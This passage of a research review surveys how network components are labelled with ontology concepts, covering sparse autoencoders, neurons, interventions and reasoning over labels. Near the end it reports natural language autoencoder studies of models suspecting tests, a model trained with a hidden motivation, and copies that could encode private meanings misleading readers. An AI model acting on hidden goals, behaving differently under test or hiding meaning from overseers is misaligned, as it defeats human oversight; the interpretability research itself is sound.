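Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced absorption by training a Matryoshka autoencoder, which has several nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activations by themselves. In their main experiment, the smallest dictionary contained the first 2,048 features, the next contained the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. A general feature in the smallest dictionary has to stay active for every case, because specific features in the larger dictionaries can't fill its gaps when the smallest one is used alone.

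For a model trained on children's stories, an ordinary autoencoder with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an ordinary autoencoder with 1,000 features, "Lily" had its own feature, and the feature for female words was not active on it. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 features also had a "Lily" feature, but its feature for female words was still active on "Lily".

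On the first-letter test in Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary autoencoder of similar design. Its reconstructions captured slightly less of the variation in the activations (70% instead of 72%), and training took about 50% longer. However, the nesting applies to groups of features, so it doesn't record that "Lily" belongs under "female words". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the method doesn't guarantee the same features from one training run to the next.

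*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder that assigns features to parents during training and sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive. If the parent is labelled "bird" and the child "eagle", the eagle feature can never be active without the bird feature, so these two features can't violate the axiom that eagle is a subclass of bird.

This rule alone does not produce meaningful pairs. One feature was active on 20% of the text and had no clear meaning, but it qualified as a parent of many others, much as every class in OWL is a subclass of Thing. Another feature responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but one of its apparent children responded to "Republican" and "Democrat" because the time feature was also weakly active on those words. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct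 the child's concept, and they designed the training to encourage this.

In tests on GPT-2 small, their autoencoder found many more pairs that met both conditions than a Matryoshka autoencoder did, and it avoided absorption about as well. Some pairs in the tree still fail the second condition, and an unusually large number of features never activate.

Enforcing the axiom through the tree can also lose correct annotations. If the bird feature fails to respond to a sentence about an eagle, the autoencoder switches off the eagle feature too. The two features then agree with Eagle ⊑ Bird, but a reasoner that relies on them gets no sign of an eagle or a bird. The autoencoder also learns the tree from the training data, so someone would still have to check whether each parent matches a superclass in the ontology, since a feature for eagles might end up under one for national symbols.

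## Limits of symbolic labels for learned representations

Feature absorption is a problem for labels that belong to a class hierarchy. Other difficulties affect all ontology labels, whether they describe filters, neurons or sparse autoencoder features.

### Dependence on test data and vocabulary

A label names the available concept that best fits a component's activations on the available inputs, so changing either the inputs or the concepts can change the label. In two earlier examples, the bird classifier received the label "pool table" when the test images were indoor scenes, and the theory of type A trains became a complicated set of conditions when the vocabulary covered only wagons.

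In language models, explanations of individual neurons can also change with the data set. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this among the reasons researchers stopped studying individual neurons, citing 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

Network Dissection assumes that a comprehensive set of concepts with labelled images exists, which Lee and colleagues call a strong assumption. If the right concept is missing, the method can only return a poorer match. A method can also return a component for a concept that the network barely represents. In *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, Gu and Tresp (2020) used example pictures to calculate a direction in the image network VGG16 for each of 47 textures, 10 materials and 11 colours. The held-out photographs closest to each direction showed the right concept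 for textures and materials, but not for colours. Only this test revealed the problem, since the method had produced a direction for every colour. Turning the photographs grey barely reduced the network's accuracy, so Gu and Tresp argue that colour matters little at that layer.

A network that has learned nothing can still yield plausible labels. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They compare this to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance.

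Repeating the labelling on a network with random weights is a useful control. Simon and Zou did this for protein features and found no matches with Swiss-Prot concepts, so chance alone does not explain the labels they gave to the trained network's features.

Researchers can also generate test inputs instead of searching a fixed collection. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trained a language model to write text that strongly activates a given direction in another model's residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer adds to. The training rewarded text whose activations pointed in nearly the same direction as the target. The trained model wrote text that activated 89% of the sparse autoencoder features held out from training. It also outperformed a search through 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words)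 on most of the held-out languages and subject areas.

A direct way to test a feature's label is to generate text that activates the feature as strongly as possible. If the label is "eagle", that text should be about eagles, and running it through the original model confirms that it activates the feature. But text written to produce an extreme activation may be unlike anything the model usually processes. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in situations that nobody has tried. No finite set of inputs, found or generated, can guarantee that a label will hold in those situations.

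### Superposition and the case for neurons

A single neuron may be the wrong thing to label. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, but the network needs to represent three concepts, A, B and C. It can give each concept a direction of length 1, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). Measured along the directions for A, B and C, they give readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative readings with zero leaves only A, and the same method works when only B or only C is present. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts are still detectable at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and the network loses all the information. Superposition therefore works only when the concepts rarely occur together.

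In this example, neither neuron stands for one concept. The first is positive for A and negative for both B and C, so the triple "neuron 1, stands for, A" leaves out its responses to B and C. Larger layers can have many more nearly perpendicular directions than neurons.

A neuron can respond to unrelated concepts without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives other possible causes, including concepts whose directions are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with individual neurons. For example, if two neurons represent two concepts with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), each neuron responds to both concepts even though there are as many neurons as concepts.

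Evidence from AlexNet supports labelling directions rather than individual neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable. Bau and colleagues found that a random rotation of AlexNet's filters removed 80% of the distinct concepts. The two findings are compatible because neurons can be better than random directions but worse than well-chosen ones.

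In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata's October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, re-examined InceptionV1, the image network that had supplied the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements but the same size and training data, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts rather than combinations of unrelated ones. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had a neuron for each kind.

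If that holds generally, it favors using ontologies, because a superclass would be the right label in the small network and its subclasses the right labels in the large one. Cammarata also examined a language model, Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures are preliminary and depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one function.

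The related things that one neuron detects often have no common superclass. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A person can easily follow these associations, but no subclass axiom connects a steam engine to a shipwreck. An ontology could record them only with a much vaguer relation, such as "associated with".

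Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some groups of its neurons for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations to zero, the model's prediction error (loss) rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Another model could use the descriptions to tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate on a passage, although distinguishing such passages from random text is an easy test. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also had the most effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

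Shone and Dunlap's study, published by Anthropic in November, examined what neurons add to the residual stream rather than what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. A researcher who looked only at the inputs would call this neuron polysemantic, although its output represents a single concept. The automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention John.

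Most of the labelling studies covered here describe components only by their inputs, so they would miss the main function of such a neuron. An ontology could easily store both facts as separate relations, for example "neuron, activates on, password cracking" and "neuron, adds, John". *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* similarly notes that researchers call a unit monosemantic for several reasons, such as activating on coherent inputs or playing a single causal role, and that a unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Some of the disagreement over neurons comes from using the word "monosemantic" for all of these criteria.

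The November work does not show that a few labelled neurons can explain an output. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An explanation that listed them all would therefore be longer for larger models, even if every label was correct.

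Neurons remain a serious alternative to sparse autoencoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of components as autoencoder features, and used the neurons to trace which parts of a model produce a given behaviour. Using neurons also avoids training a second network that may absorb one concept into another.

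### Activation and use

A component can respond reliably to a concept without affecting the output. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt a definition in which part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and manipulating it changes the role that the concept plays in the prediction. For example, a part represents addition if it activates whenever the model adds and removing it leaves the model unable to add.

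Gu and Tresp tested the second requirement in VGG16. For each of 1,000 classes, they recorded which neurons in one layer were active on images of that class. They then changed that layer in four ways while the network processed 50,000 photographs, and measured the probability the network gave the correct class.

| Change to the layer | Average change in probability |
|---|---|
| Raise the neuron most often active for the class | +0.000001 |
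| Raise a random neuron | −0.0000007 |
| Keep only the neurons linked to the class | +0.193 |
| Keep a random selection of the same size | +0.000004 |

Gu and Tresp raised a single neuron's activation to one and a half times the largest in the layer, with almost no effect. Keeping the group of neurons linked to a class raised the probability of that class by about 19 percentage points. They conclude that concepts correspond to directions rather than single neurons.

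The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers increased the single neuron's activation but tested the group by removing every neuron outside it, which also removed evidence for competing classes. Increasing the activation of the whole group would have been a better match. Still, a label on the most active neuron would clearly have explained very little about what determined the output.

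Later interventions had more mixed results. Lee and colleagues report that, in networks that generate pictures, removing the units that represent trees produced scenes with fewer trees. The Lisbon group reliably changed a train classifier's answer by altering 11 to 21 neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

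Single neurons can be effective if researchers choose them carefully. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by both what activates them and what they contribute. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Steering models with these vectors worked about as well as trained steering methods. The conflict with Gu and Tresp is limited, because the vector that one neuron adds changes many of the residual stream's values at once. For detecting harmful text, the selected neurons were generally better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

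Sparse autoencoder features have the same gap between activation and effect. Automatic systems describe a feature from the text that activates it, without checking what the feature does to the output. In one much-cited demonstration, researchers raised a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum activation. When asked for the best way to reach a shop down the street, the model answered "Walk across the bridge" instead of "Walk". Ronge and colleagues reproduced this kind of steering in Llama 3.1 8B, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. They also had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes, a particular problem for an ontology with many closely related classes.

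Testing every label with an intervention would help, but a single successful intervention is weak evidence for a label if another explanation predicts the same effect. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. For example, the label "crosswalk" for the scene classifier's neuron could be tested against the obvious alternative, "street".

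### The accumulation of errors in proofs

A logical proof needs every one of its premises to be right. Suppose a proof depends on three labels, each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

or about 86%. With ten labels it falls to 60%. Independence matters less than one might expect for a short proof. If the errors always occur together, all three labels are right 95% of the time, and if they never occur together, the figure is 85%. For ten labels, the range is 50% to 95%.

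The situation is better than this calculation suggests, for two reasons. A conclusion can be true even if one premise is false, although the proof is then no longer a good explanation. A conclusion may also have several proofs. If two proofs use different labels with independent errors, and each has an 86% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 98%. However, the 95% figure must be the share of the system's assertions of a label that are correct. A detector with a high hit rate can still give mostly false alarms when the concept is rare, as with the crosswalk neuron.

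Probabilistic reasoning, which RevelioNN uses to rank justifications, keeps track of this uncertainty. It can also combine several proofs of the same conclusion. For the trains, type B means a passenger train or a train that is both long and a freight train. Suppose the probes give probabilities of 0.95 for a long train, 0.9 for a freight train and 0.4 for a passenger train. The long-freight proof has a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the probability of type B is

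1 − (1 − 0.855) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.913

The answer is reliable only if the probes are calibrated, so that a probe that outputs 0.9 is right in nine out of ten such cases. The calculation, like RevelioNN's, also assumes that the readings are independent. Finding every proof can take exponentially long in a large ontology.

Abductive reasoning starts from the output and looks for the most plausible facts that would explain it. Suppose the network outputs "type B" and the probes give 0.9 for a long train, 0.45 for a freight train and 0.05 for a passenger train. With a cut-off of 0.5, only "long train" becomes an assertion, so the reasoner cannot prove type B. An abductive system would add the assumption that the train carries freight, because this completes the proof and is much more plausible than assuming a passenger train.

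This could supply explanations where the Lisbon system found none, which happened for 3% of network B's images. But abduction assumes the output needs a justification in the ontology's terms. If the network answered "type B" because of a mark in the background, the system would still propose a freight train, and the explanation would hide the mistake.

Inconsistency-tolerant reasoning deals with labels that contradict each other, such as "empty train" and "has a freight wagon". The reasoner considers each largest subset of the assertions that is consistent, called a repair. If the probes also report a long train, there are two:

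- long train, empty train
- long train, has a freight wagon

A cautious system accepts only conclusions that follow from both repairs. It keeps "long train" but not "type A", which follows from "empty train" in the first repair and has no support in the second. This prevents one bad reading from making every conclusion unreliable, but it does not catch errors that cause no contradiction. An ontology with more disjointness axioms, which state that nothing belongs to both of two classes, would expose more errors.

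### Silent detectors and unstated facts

OWL treats an unstated fact as unknown, but people usually read an inactive detector as "no". In the toy ontology from the beginning, a road scene that contains no vehicle is an empty road. Suppose a crosswalk detector is active on image 8 and a vehicle detector is not. The crosswalk makes image 8 a road scene. The reasoner can classify it as an empty road only if we take the inactive vehicle detector to mean that the image contains no vehicle. Otherwise, a search for empty roads will not return image 8.

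The better reading depends on how often the detector misses vehicles and how common vehicles are. Suppose it activates on 80% of scenes with vehicles and never on scenes without them. On country roads, where 10 of 100 scenes contain a vehicle, it is inactive on 2 of those and on the other 90, so reading inactivity as "no vehicle" is wrong 2% of the time. In a busy city, where 95 of 100 scenes contain one, the same detector is inactive on 19 of those and on the other 5, so "no vehicle" is wrong 79% of the time.

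The open-world reading avoids this error but can leave the reasoner able to infer very little, since it cannot conclude "empty road" until someone states that nothing in the image is a vehicle. If a later annotation then adds a bus, the knowledge base becomes contradictory. A database that treats missing facts as false would withdraw "empty road", but OWL never withdraws a conclusion when it receives more facts.

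A practical compromise is to decide separately for each concept whether to assert its presence, its absence, or nothing. For example, a system could assert "vehicle" when a probe's probability is above 0.95, "no vehicle" when it is below 0.05, and nothing in between. This requires probabilities that are accurate for the kind of pictures in use. An inactive sparse autoencoder feature is a particularly poor basis for asserting that a concept is absent, because of feature absorption.

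### Concepts that people have not named

Curators can add classes only for concepts that someone has thought of. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people. They treat it as a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise well, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this is true. Annotation with an ontology requires the stronger assumption that the network's concepts are already in the ontology's vocabulary or can be built from it with "and", "or", "not" and relations.

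Free text removes that restriction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses three copies of a language model. The first remains unchanged and supplies the activations. The second turns an activation into a written explanation, and the third tries to recover the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the recovered activation is close to the original. The explanation replaces the long list of active features that a sparse autoencoder would produce.

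The explanations can describe things that few ontologies would include. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the explanations indicated that the model had already planned to end the rhyme with "rabbit". In a simulated blackmail scenario, one explanation read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model had written nothing like that. That sentence would be hard to express in OWL even with all the right classes, because description logics have no ordinary way to say that someone suspects a statement to be true.

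Anthropic also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation. An automated investigator with access to the explanations identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without them, but it still failed most of the time.

The main weakness of natural language autoencoders is that their explanations of activations can be wrong. One explanation mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text the model was processing. Readers can catch this kind of error by checking the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training does not explicitly reward explanations for being faithful or easy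 to interpret. One copy of the model writes the explanation, and another reconstructs the activation from it. If the two copies came to use a phrase in a private sense, the reconstruction could be excellent while the phrase misled human readers. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods. The method also requires a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation.

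Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of a network's mechanisms by dividing it into interpretable parts. By December 2026, it was instead giving priority to work that can help with safety within about 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Lindsey also reports that a complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on such tools, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

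Text explanations don't support formal deduction, because no axioms connect them, just as none connected the free-text descriptions of protein features. A program can't prove that two explanations contradict each other, or find every explanation that falls under a general class. Another language model can judge these things, often very well, but its judgement isn't guaranteed to be correct.

In practice, people who use free text soon need categories again. Anthropic reports that explanations indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary use. To produce those figures, someone had to decide which explanations count as "awareness of being tested", a category that works much like a class in a small vocabulary. It would be sensible to collect free-text explanations first, then define classes for the themes that matter and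 run a reasoner on them. Assigning text to classes would add its own errors, which would accumulate in proofs like any others.

Feng's generated examples are a third option. They are texts that activate a direction rather than descriptions of it, and anyone with access to the model can confirm that they activate it. They were about as useful as the written explanations for identifying the concepts behind steering vectors. They would also be natural positive examples for concept induction, which could look for a class that covers them.

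### Whether ontologies help the people who read the explanations

The usual reason for accepting these limits is that people understand an ontology's terms and relations. In their review, Maddalena and colleagues found little direct evidence that this makes explanations easier to understand. They searched the Scopus database for articles from 2018 to 2025, kept 28 of the 440 records, and added three influential works they already knew.

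Even the positive results in the review are mostly indirect evidence of users' trust or understanding. One study grouped a model's inputs by sets of genes, including sets from the Gene Ontology. The model still predicted well, and its explanations agreed with known biology. Maddalena and colleagues take this as a sign of greater trust among users, but predictive accuracy does not measure trust or understanding. They cite preliminary user feedback for another system, which arranges part of a network to match expert-defined groups of genes. A third system, which links highlighted parts of proteins to Gene Ontology terms, has had no formal user evaluation.

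The review may have missed relevant work because it covered only one database and excluded conference proceedings, where AI researchers publish many of their results. It found that most systems use ontologies superficially, to define terms or provide context. Richer axioms could therefore have benefits that have not been tested.

The user studies of concept induction and OCCAM measured which explanation people liked or thought accurate. A fluent explanation can score well on that measure even if it is wrong about the network, so these studies do not establish whether the explanations are correct. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

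A better test would ask people to predict what the network will do. Researchers could give one group an explanation with ontology terms and a proof, a second group the same concepts as a plain list, and a third group no explanation. They could then change the picture, for example by removing the crosswalk, and ask each participant whether the network will still answer "street". If the ontology helps, the first group should predict correctly more often than the other two, including on pictures the network gets wrong.
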